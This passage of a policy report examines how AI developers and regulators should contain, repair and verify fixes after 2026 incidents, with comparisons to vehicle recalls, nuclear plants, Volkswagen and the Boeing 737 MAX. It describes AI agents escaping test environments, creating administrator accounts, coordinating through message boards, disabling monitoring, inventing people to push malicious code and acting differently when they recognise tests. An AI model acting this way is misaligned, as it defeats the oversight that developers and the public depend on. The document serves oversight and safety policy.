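| Deadlines | "As soon as practicable" | Containment in 2 days, search in 10, repair in 21 |
| Test of success | "We will monitor effectiveness" | 5,000 long jobs that the company has not seen, without an unapproved deletion |
| Conditions for resuming work | "When it is safe to do so" | Deletion stays off until the agent passes the test and the named manager signs |
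| Remaining risk | "None expected" | The agent can still damage files inside the project folder |

Containment has to reach every copy of the faulty system. On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts agents had created and disabled 311 repositories agents had used for messages. Three days later staff reported that they had shut down all work with the model family behind the attack, but on 29 July they shut down another version they had missed. A plan should list the copies so that somebody can check each one. Temporary measures also need a review date, or a company may leave a feature off for months and consider the problem solved.

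An explanation of a fault is too shallow if the fault could return after the company has dealt with the cause it identified. "Human error" is nearly always too shallow, because another person can make the same mistake. A company can sometimes test its explanation by reproducing the fault. Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments, in which a model can earn rewards by cheating, had contributed to its incidents, so it deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, while the company's ordinary models misbehaved less.

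The experiment shows that such training can produce this behaviour, but not that it did so in the real incidents. Anthropic later looked for the source of its models' biased reasoning and could not find a single root cause. A company in that position should say so in its plan and rely more on containment until it knows more.

Some causes are easier to remove, such as test tasks that have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the attack its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution before they begin.

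American nuclear inspectors distinguish the "extent of condition" (where else the same fault exists) from the "extent of cause" (what other faults the same cause could produce). With the coding agent, the company would search first for other products that lose the rule about deletion, and then for any other safety limit that exists only as an instruction. OpenAI's repair in early July did not address the full extent of cause. Staff blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, but agents could still reach a shared service connected to the internet.

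A repair that makes a fault impossible is generally better than one that relies on people or models to behave well. File permissions stop the coding agent even if it has lost its instructions. Staff training is much weaker, but companies like it because they can finish it in an afternoon and document it with an attendance list. Training can still count as a repair if the company measures its effect. Suppose reviewers have been dismissing correct warnings from a monitor, as Anthropic's did. The company could slip 100 known problems into their queue before the training and another 100 a month afterwards, then commit to further changes unless wrong dismissals fall from, say, 15 to no more than two.

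The repair also has to reach the people who need it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a dangerous flaw that OpenAI found in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had fixed the error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous. But they did not release a new version at the time, so systems using the published version kept the flaw.

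The person responsible needs the authority and budget to do the work. Without them, that person can be blamed for the problem but can't fix it. If the work takes longer than planned, they should tell the regulator before the deadline passes and explain what will protect people in the meantime.

Few repairs remove a risk entirely, so the plan should state what could still go wrong and who decided to accept that risk. In its safety assessment of Astra, the model it released in September, OpenAI acknowledged that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the models to evade the monitors, but the admission is important because those monitors are a large part of OpenAI's repair.

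### What older regulators require

| | Vehicle recalls | Nuclear plants | Aviation's company disclosure programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the plan | The carmaker chooses the remedy, and the regulator can challenge it later | Plant managers, though the regulator can require its own consent before a restart | An FAA inspector must accept it |
| What happens if the repair fails | The regulator can investigate and order a better remedy; owners may get a replacement or refund | More inspections, penalties or a longer shutdown | The FAA can reopen the case and seek a penalty |
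| When the case closes | Progress reports normally end after six quarters, but the duty to repair continues | The plant closes its own record; the regulator closes serious findings after inspecting the repair | When the FAA has checked that the company completed the fix |

An American carmaker that decides a defect affects safety has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its report describes the defect, the vehicles affected, the events that led to the decision and the proposed remedy. The company must notify owners within 60 days of that report and repair the vehicles free of charge. Every quarter it tells NHTSA how many vehicles it has repaired, which measures progress better than an announcement that a repair is available.

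NHTSA doesn't approve remedies beforehand, so a carmaker can issue a weak one. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to update their software because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. In April 2024, after crashes involving cars that had received the update, NHTSA began investigating whether it was adequate. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part. An AI developer could make the same mistake by releasing a safety limit as an optional setting.

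Federal rules require nuclear plants to promptly find and correct any condition that harms quality, such as a failed part or a departure from procedure. If the condition is significant, the plant must also determine the cause, prevent a recurrence, document both and report them to management. A plant may record thousands of problems a year, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects samples instead of approving each plan. After a more serious finding, its inspectors check whether the plant has identified the root cause, where else the problem exists and what else the cause has affected. They also check that the plant has chosen a way to measure whether the fix worked.

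The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows what can happen when staff treat symptoms without finding the cause. In March 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin stainless lining to hold the pressure. Staff had cleaned up acid deposits and replaced clogged air filters without tracing the leak. The plant stayed shut for two years. The commission set restart conditions for the company's management and its system for correcting problems as well as the lid, because a new lid alone would not have stopped staff from overlooking another leak.

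Aviation's disclosure programme requires a plan from the start. The airline's written report must describe the immediate action it took and propose a "comprehensive fix" to stop the violation from recurring, with a timetable and a company official responsible for it. If the airline doesn't carry out the accepted fix, the FAA can withdraw the lenient letter of correction and begin a penalty case. Southwest's uninspected aircraft showed that this safeguard depends on the inspector who accepts the plan.

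The approval an AI company needs for its plan could depend on how serious the fault is. A company could approve its own plan for a minor fault and list it in a quarterly report. If an agent had escaped its test environment or entered an outside organisation's systems, the regulator would have to accept the plan, and for the most serious faults it would also have to agree before the company restarted the AI system. The company should never wait for approval before containing a fault. The main objection is that a small regulator could delay urgent repairs or approve technical work that it doesn't understand. A deadline for its decision, perhaps ten working days, would limit the delay, and the company should stay responsible for the result even if the regulator accepted the plan.

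The regulator could close the case once the repair had passed its test, been applied to every version in use, and then worked for a set period, such as 90 days. If the fault returned, the regulator would reopen the case, and the company would have to explain what its first account of the cause got wrong or left out before proposing another repair.

### The AI repairs of 2026

The next table compares the nine parts of a plan with the repairs OpenAI and Anthropic made and the recovery advice three US agencies gave in October.

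| Part | OpenAI, from 20 July to October | Anthropic, mainly 31 August | US federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Stopped the tests, then paused some training | Paused hacking tests and higher-risk training | Shut down affected agents and pause similar ones |
| Cause | Weak isolation and four patterns of misbehaviour | Open internet access; model behaviour only partly explained | Preserve evidence and have people verify key facts |
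| Search elsewhere | Reviewed past activity and informed over 100 organisations | Searched recent tests, later 481 million records | Check similar agents for the same failure |
| Permanent repair | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, then no internet access | Stronger isolation, blocking of escapes, rules for outside testers | Rebuild from verified copies and fix vulnerabilities |
| Responsible person | Teams, without names | None named | Leadership must accept the risk |
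| Deadlines | None for completion | None for completion | None |
| Test of success | A test based on the attack; agents tried to break out | Simulated versions of the incidents | Replay the incident |
| Conditions for resuming | Separate checks on each type of work | Specific monitors and reviews | Working monitors, network limits and shutdown controls |
| Remaining risk | Partly disclosed | Disclosed with failure rates | Record the risk accepted |

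OpenAI's work after 20 July was far more thorough than its repair two weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company first stopped its most capable models from running code in its research systems or using tools that could reach the internet. It then examined each type of work before letting that work resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

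A regulator could easily check compliance with one of the new rules. When monitors detect that an agent has probably crossed a critical security limit, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't. The regulator could compare the times of the alarms with the times of the pauses. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

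Outsiders would find it much harder to track the rest of the plan. OpenAI's technical report lists more than 30 measures but gives no completion date or named owner for any of them. Its "Changes made" section includes tools the company was still developing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It is sensible to improve security for several reasons at once, but the company then needs to say which measure corrects which cause.

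In September, after the large training run had restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The route was new, but the escape was similar enough that a nuclear inspector would have asked whether the August search for related weaknesses had been wide enough. OpenAI paused training again. This time it barred internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws before resuming on 1 October. Requiring this kind of test before a restart is better than requiring only a completed list of upgrades, because the test can show that an upgrade doesn't work.

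Anthropic set more specific conditions for resuming tests and training. It restarted its own hacking tests with a new monitor that could block an escape attempt, end the task and alert a person. Outside testers could resume if they followed written practices, such as checking the test environment before every evaluation. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments stayed off until a person had reviewed them, and others stayed off until the company had updated the monitor.

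Such reviews do not catch everything. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and required each repaired one to pass a new review. It found problems in more than 10% of them, but acknowledged in August that some flawed environments still got through. It also disclosed that in a simulated version of its most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. That is a large improvement, but 30% would be a poor result in any test of whether a repair had worked, so Anthropic still depends heavily on its containment.

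The federal practices come closest to a complete recovery procedure. They advise operators to confirm that the monitors and shutdown controls work before any restart, and to replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. They also address the risk, peculiar to AI, that a careless repair during training can teach a model to hide its behaviour. Anthropic had adapted the monitor it uses in training to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it. But the federal practices are voluntary, and National Law Review's summary of them contains no deadline, no requirement for a regulator's consent and no minimum number of replays.

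### How many clean runs are enough

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs, or about 8%. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. Suppose a developer fixes its model and wants to show that the rate is now below 1%.

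The calculation starts by assuming that the repair fell short and the rate is still 1%. Each run then has a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance of n clean runs in a row is 0.99ⁿ. The developer needs enough runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The developer therefore needs 299 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%. If the rate were 1% or more, all 299 runs would be clean at most 5% of the time. Dividing three by the target rate gives nearly the same number of runs.

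| Rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 8% | 36 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 23,500 | About 70,400 |

The last row uses the rate of break-ins found in Anthropic's first search of its records. Few companies would repeat a long hacking exercise 70,000 times to test one fix, so a plan for very rare faults also needs other evidence.

A few clean test results are weak evidence that a fix works. After OpenAI rebuilt its software service in July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. OpenAI did not present these attempts as a test, and three failures could not have ruled out a success rate as high as 63%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that used difficult tasks from the July evaluation to tempt models into attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in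 none, but OpenAI didn't say how many tests it ran. If it ran 50, Astra's true rate could still be nearly 6%, while 1,000 clean tests would put it below 0.3%.

The company has to choose the number of runs before it starts. If one run fails, it needs 473 runs in total, not 299, to show that the failure rate is below 1%. It also has to report every attempt, because a company whose agent still misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing a single 299-run test, but a roughly even chance of passing at least once in fourteen attempts.

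The more customers use the system, the lower the rate needs to be. The coding agent's test of 5,000 clean jobs would show that unapproved deletions occur in fewer than 0.06% of long jobs. If customers run 100,000 such jobs a week, that rate still allows up to 60 unapproved deletions a week. This is another reason to enforce the limit through file permissions, which the company can inspect directly.

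AISI's overall figure of 8% also combines very different rates for individual models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs. AISI tested it in 43 runs, so its rate was about 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one in 35 runs, and the other five models had none in a combined 44. Anthropic would therefore need to test Mythos 5 separately, because clean runs from other models would not show whether the fix to Mythos 5 had worked.

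The formula assumes that one run doesn't influence another. In AISI's exercise, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents had done much the same through their message boards. Between runs, a tester should therefore clear away everything the agents left behind. The tester should also test separately whether agents working at the same time can find a new way to communicate.

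### When the test differs from real use

Even 2,995 clean runs prove little if the test leaves out the conditions that cause the fault. Suppose the coding agent deletes files only in jobs that last over six hours, and does so in 10% of them. If a fifth of customers' jobs are that long, the overall failure rate is 2%. Engineers who test the repair only on one-hour jobs will see no failures, even if the repair does nothing and the customers' rate is still 2%.

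AISI's tests differed from ordinary use in the opposite direction. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within the rules. Its 8% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what customers would see. But developers run their own tests under similar conditions, and most of the 2026 incidents happened in those tests, so a fix meant for the laboratory has to work under those conditions too.

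Clean runs are also much weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. A model might recognise 90% of tests and always behave well in them, but misbehave in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. Testers would then see it misbehave in only 1% of their runs. To correct for this, the limit from the formula has to be divided by the share of tests that the model fails to recognise, so 299 clean runs here would show only that the rate in real use is below 10%. If the model recognised every test, no number of clean runs would show how it behaves elsewhere.

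Anthropic's evidence suggests that simulated tests can also overstate how badly a model would behave on a real system. In its simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better on a system they believed was real. But Mythos 5 had also said its surroundings were simulated while it was attacking real systems. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic is cautious about applying its simulated results to the real world, and a regulator should be equally cautious about a developer's test runs that show no problems.

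A plan can reduce these problems without solving them. The company can base its test jobs on records of real work, including the longest and strangest jobs, and let the regulator add some that the company has not seen. It can report separately on the runs in which the model mentioned being tested. It can return the repaired system to a small group of customers first, monitor it closely, and count the work it does for them as part of the test.

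The safest fixes limit the damage whatever the model believes about its situation. But a company that uses several layers of protection may claim more for them than it has shown. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs and a monitor misses 5% of misbehaviour, harm should get through in only 0.05% of runs, provided the monitor is no more likely to miss the dangerous cases than the others. That condition failed in Anthropic's most serious incident, because the reasoning that led the model to continue its attack also led one of the monitors to find nothing wrong. A company that relies on two layers should test them together on the cases most likely to defeat both.

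## How a regulator checks reports and repairs

Even when a company has tested its repair well, the regulator still relies on the company's own account. Before accepting that account, the regulator has to judge whether the report is complete, look for unreported problems and test the repair. It then tells other companies what it learned, and escalates if the reporting company stalls.

The Volkswagen diesel scandal involved nearly all of this work. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove two diesel Volkswagens on ordinary roads and found that they emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, although the cars passed in the laboratory. They published the results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled about 500,000 cars that December for a software update. California's air regulator tested updated cars and found little improvement. It and the Environmental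 Protection Agency then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until the company explained why the road and laboratory results differed. Volkswagen had not given the reason in more than a year of questioning, but the threat to the next year's sales led it to admit in September 2015 that its software recognised the official test and ran the pollution controls fully only during that test.

### Judging whether a report is complete

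METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request and planned to spend two days at the company. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they stayed for six days over three visits and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Less expert reviewers might have written their report from the incomplete set.

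A regulator can look for gaps in a developer's records without reading all of them. If the developer numbers its test runs, missing numbers need an explanation. Computing bills show roughly how many runs took place, and a victim's server logs show what the agents did on those servers. Records can have gaps even when the staff are honest. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI said in October that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

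The amount of material also makes checking difficult. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes the METR and Redwood researchers admitting that they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement was much worse than a human researcher's. A regulator with millions of records will have to do the same, so its staff should read a random sample of the records that the AI agents judged harmless.

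Companies also remove confidential details from reports before publishing them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) objected that under OpenAI's proposed federal law, the company would write its safety framework, report on it and decide what to withhold. The proposed yearly audit would test whether the company had followed its framework, but not whether its report was complete or its redactions justified. Khan suggests that companies file the full version confidentially with a regulator and that somebody else settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic has already voluntarily given METR (2026) the unredacted version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR assessed the redactions in its published review.

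A complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and broad questions. A regulator therefore needs staff who can assess a report's reasoning, in addition to staff who check that it is complete.

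### Looking for problems nobody reported

| Means of checking | What it can reveal | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Original records, and whether controls work in practice | Advance warning; risky work moved elsewhere; inspectors who don't understand what they see |
| Independent audit | Whether the company followed its written rules | Weak rules, a narrow assignment, or an auditor who wants next year's contract |
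| Evaluators inside the company | Everyday decisions, and models before release | Limits on what they see, whom they meet and what they publish |
| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment and pressure on staff | Fear of dismissal, confidentiality agreements, or work divided so that nobody sees the whole |
| Reports from affected outsiders | Events the company missed or described wrongly | Victims who notice nothing, can't identify the developer or settle privately |
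| Penalties for concealment | Facts that companies would otherwise leave out | A low chance of discovery, or a company that can plausibly claim ignorance |

*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2013) describes a field experiment in which Norway's environmental regulator randomly assigned companies to be inspected or to audit themselves. The self-audited companies reported fewer violations than inspectors found at the others. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have broken the rules about equally often, so the self-audits must have left violations out. Some companies may have hidden violations, and others may not have known where to look.

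There are too few frontier developers to divide into two groups like this, but a regulator could divide one developer's tests. Suppose it picks 400 series of tests at random. It searches the records of 200 itself, and the developer searches the other 200. If the regulator finds 24 reportable incidents and the developer finds 10, the developer is probably missing or omitting more than half. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in forty.

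### Estimating how many incidents are missing

A regulator can also estimate under-reporting by comparing two lists, a method that biologists use to count fish. In an invented example, companies report 30 incidents in a year and outsiders find 20, of which 8 appear on both lists. Companies therefore reported 8 of the 20 incidents that outsiders found, or 40%. If they reported 40% of all incidents, their 30 reports imply a total of 75:

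estimated total = 30 × 20 ÷ 8 = 75

The two lists together contain 42 different incidents (30 + 20 − 8), which leaves an estimated 33 that nobody has seen.

The calculation assumes the lists are independent, meaning an incident's presence on one list doesn't change its chance of being on the other. Companies break this assumption when they report an incident because outsiders have already published it. Suppose that happened with four of the eight shared incidents. Removing those four from the companies' list leaves 26 incidents on it and an overlap of 4, so the estimated total rises to 130 (26 × 20 ÷ 4), of which 88 are unseen.

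Incidents that never leave the company cause a worse error, because outsiders can't find them. Suppose 16 of the companies' 30 reports concerned outside organisations and 14 were internal. The method then estimates that 40 incidents affected outside organisations (16 × 20 ÷ 8), but it can't estimate the number of internal ones. The original answer of 75 is right only if companies also reported 40% of the internal incidents. If they reported 10%, there were 140 internal incidents and 180 in total.

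Both errors make the problem look smaller than it is. The estimate can also be too high, for example if outsiders stop investigating incidents that a company has reported, or if the two lists describe the same event so differently that nobody matches the entries. It is also uncertain because the numbers are small. With ten matches instead of eight, the estimate would be 60, and with six it would be 100. A regulator shouldn't fine anyone based on such an estimate, but it can use one to decide how many inspectors to send. Random inspections would also give the regulator a better second list, because the incidents on it wouldn't depend on publicity or on what the company chose to disclose.

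### Testing, sharing and escalating

The regulator should run its own tests of a repair, as California did with the updated Volkswagens. Testing advanced AI carries a risk, however. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during evaluations by outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute. A regulator that runs such tests needs to isolate the models at least as well as it requires companies to.

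Once a repair has passed, other developers need to know about the fault. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order the owners of every aircraft of a given type to inspect or repair a part. An AI regulator could send developers a confidential notice describing the failure, the conditions that cause it and how to search for it. The notice can leave out the developer's name and the details an attacker would need.

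California's case against OpenAI has escalated further than any other over the incidents of 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September, issued a subpoena later that month and sued on 16 November, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His office counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents and says the company has not answered detailed questions about them. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to the subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

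No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major developer has identified, and pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned and its notices to affected organisations. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state wants a court order requiring safe testing. The state bases its claims on consumer protection and public nuisance law because officials had decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold of the state's AI safety law. A regulator with its own power to demand records and fine a company for each day of delay could escalate without proving a full case about the underlying conduct.

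### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators short of experts sometimes authorise a company's own employees to check its work. About 1,500 Boeing employees were doing this for the FAA when Boeing developed the 737 MAX, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw them. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. MCAS contributed to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, that killed 346 people.

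The US House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure.

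Boeing later gave the software more power and extended it to low-speed flight. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements about this change. The group left MCAS out of its training report, and airlines' manuals did not explain it. (A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.)

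The FAA also failed to act firmly on what it knew. After the first crash, it estimated that without a repair the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to the symptoms and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of systems that control an aircraft without a pilot's command. The FAA now approves the people who act on its behalf inside large manufacturers, assigns them advisers, and can fine supervisors who interfere with their work. It can't delegate decisions about new and unusual safety-critical features until it has reviewed them itself. In 2024 an expert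 panel required by the Act reported that a reorganisation at Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against employees who act for the FAA but had not eliminated them.

Delegation leaves an AI regulator with a similar weakness, because a developer can change a system after the regulator has assessed it. An agent that could only read files in the spring may be able to send email by the autumn. The developer should have to report any such increase in an agent's powers directly to the regulator. The staff who check the system should also be able to call the regulator without a manager's permission.

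### Audits of AI developers

Illinois passed the first American law that requires independent audits of frontier developers. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which requires developers to publish a safety framework, among other things. A summary by the software distributor Carahsoft adds that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and that the developer must publish a redacted report within 30 days.

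Two gaps could make these audits weaker than they appear. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. AI safety auditors are still developing such standards, which financial auditors have had for generations. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law also gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Developers must keep that report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward, so Illinois could add a right of access fairly easily.

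The developer also chooses and hires its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) tested this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors working under these rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed, but it is strong evidence against letting developers choose and pay their own auditors.

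Two California bills introduced in 2025 covered private certifiers and auditors of AI. SB 813, as first written, would have let the state license private organisations to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. It resembled Dean Ball's proposal for private governance and, like that proposal, would have needed officials who could spot a lax certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and give the public a way to report their misconduct. A register of complaints could expose an auditor whose clients keep having accidents, but only once those accidents have happened.

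The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses access or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined for that alone, up to the same maximum as for failing to report an incident. It is less clear how far these powers cover models that a company uses only internally, which matters because many of the 2026 incidents happened before release.

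### Employees who speak up

None of these checks works well against managers who set out to hide something, because the managers control much of what an auditor or inspector sees. But an employee can tell the regulator which records to request. The regulator's staff can also expose its failures. The FAA's leniency towards Southwest Airlines became public because two of the agency's inspectors went to Congress.

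California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for employees who work on catastrophic risk, and to update them monthly on their reports. Illinois has added stronger internal reporting duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the EU, the AI Office has run a confidential reporting channel since November 2025, and the general law against retaliation has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An internal channel can get a fault fixed quickly, but it does little good if the person running it answers to the manager who caused the problem.

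Staff also judge the risk of speaking up by what happens to their colleagues. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they may discourage others from talking to outsiders. Companies need to protect their secrets, but the law can clarify what employees may share by stating that no confidentiality agreement prevents them from giving safety information to the regulator. The regulator must then keep that information secure.

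A whistleblower's account is most useful to a regulator as a reason to request particular records before anyone can delete them. The regulator shouldn't treat the account as proof, because an engineer may know one part of a system and misunderstand another, or may have a grievance.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Six METR employees have had Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems since October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations on 16 November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A dash in the table marks a detail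 missing from these accounts.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Limited to that subject | Needs Anthropic's approval |
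| Faculty (part of Accenture), at Anthropic | Models, safeguards and alignment | Promised as comparable to an employee's; details unsettled in October | – |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they meet | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
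| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, at first | – |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, documents and researchers | No public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", not defined further | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

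OpenAI voluntarily invited evaluators who can find things its own staff have missed. But thezvi points out that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what a regulator most needs to know. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

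Companies have legitimate reasons for some of these limits. Evaluators could pass secrets to a competitor, and attackers could target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But some information a company wants to protect, such as how it trains a model, can also be evidence of how dangerous the model is. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets the evaluator publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers, which seems fair to both sides.

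Most of what the evaluators had delivered by mid-November came from earlier or shorter projects. METR published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. On 22 October it released the results of a three-week test in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses, as METR had at Anthropic in March. As of 5 November, METR's publications list included no separate report on its employee-level work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's four new agreements were too recent to have produced results.

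An evaluator's independence also depends on what it would lose by offending the company. METR accepts no payment for assessing risks, but developers give it access and computing credits. After the Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood stood by their findings, but acknowledged to Reuters that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators had influenced their judgement when writing and redacting the report. Accenture, which helps businesses deploy AI, has a larger commercial interest. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

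A law could fix the main weakness by requiring evaluators to tell the regulator whenever a company refuses them access or ends their work early. Braithwaite proposed much the same duty for compliance directors in 1982. The company could still keep a secret from being published, but it could no longer hide from the regulator that an evaluator's question had gone unanswered.

### The American and British testing institutes

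Neither the American nor the British government's testing institute is a regulator, and both depend largely on companies' cooperation to see models before release. The American one, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has a much smaller budget. Lee and Hedlin put it at $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for the UK AI Security Institute. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives $10 million, about one-eighth of the British figure. The two accounts may cover different years or funds. METR, a private nonprofit, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, though it may spend the money over several years.

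At an assumed $300,000 per specialist, $10 million would pay for about 33 people, with nothing left for computing. OpenAI's plan for a federal law would expand CAISSI's role by requiring it to evaluate each frontier model before release. But CAISSI couldn't block a release, and the developer could release the model anyway if CAISSI missed its deadline. Khan observes that the centre's capacity limits how effective such a requirement can be. Anthropic's own proposal would let the government block or reverse a deployment, which would avoid that problem, but a slow or mistaken evaluation would then have worse consequences.

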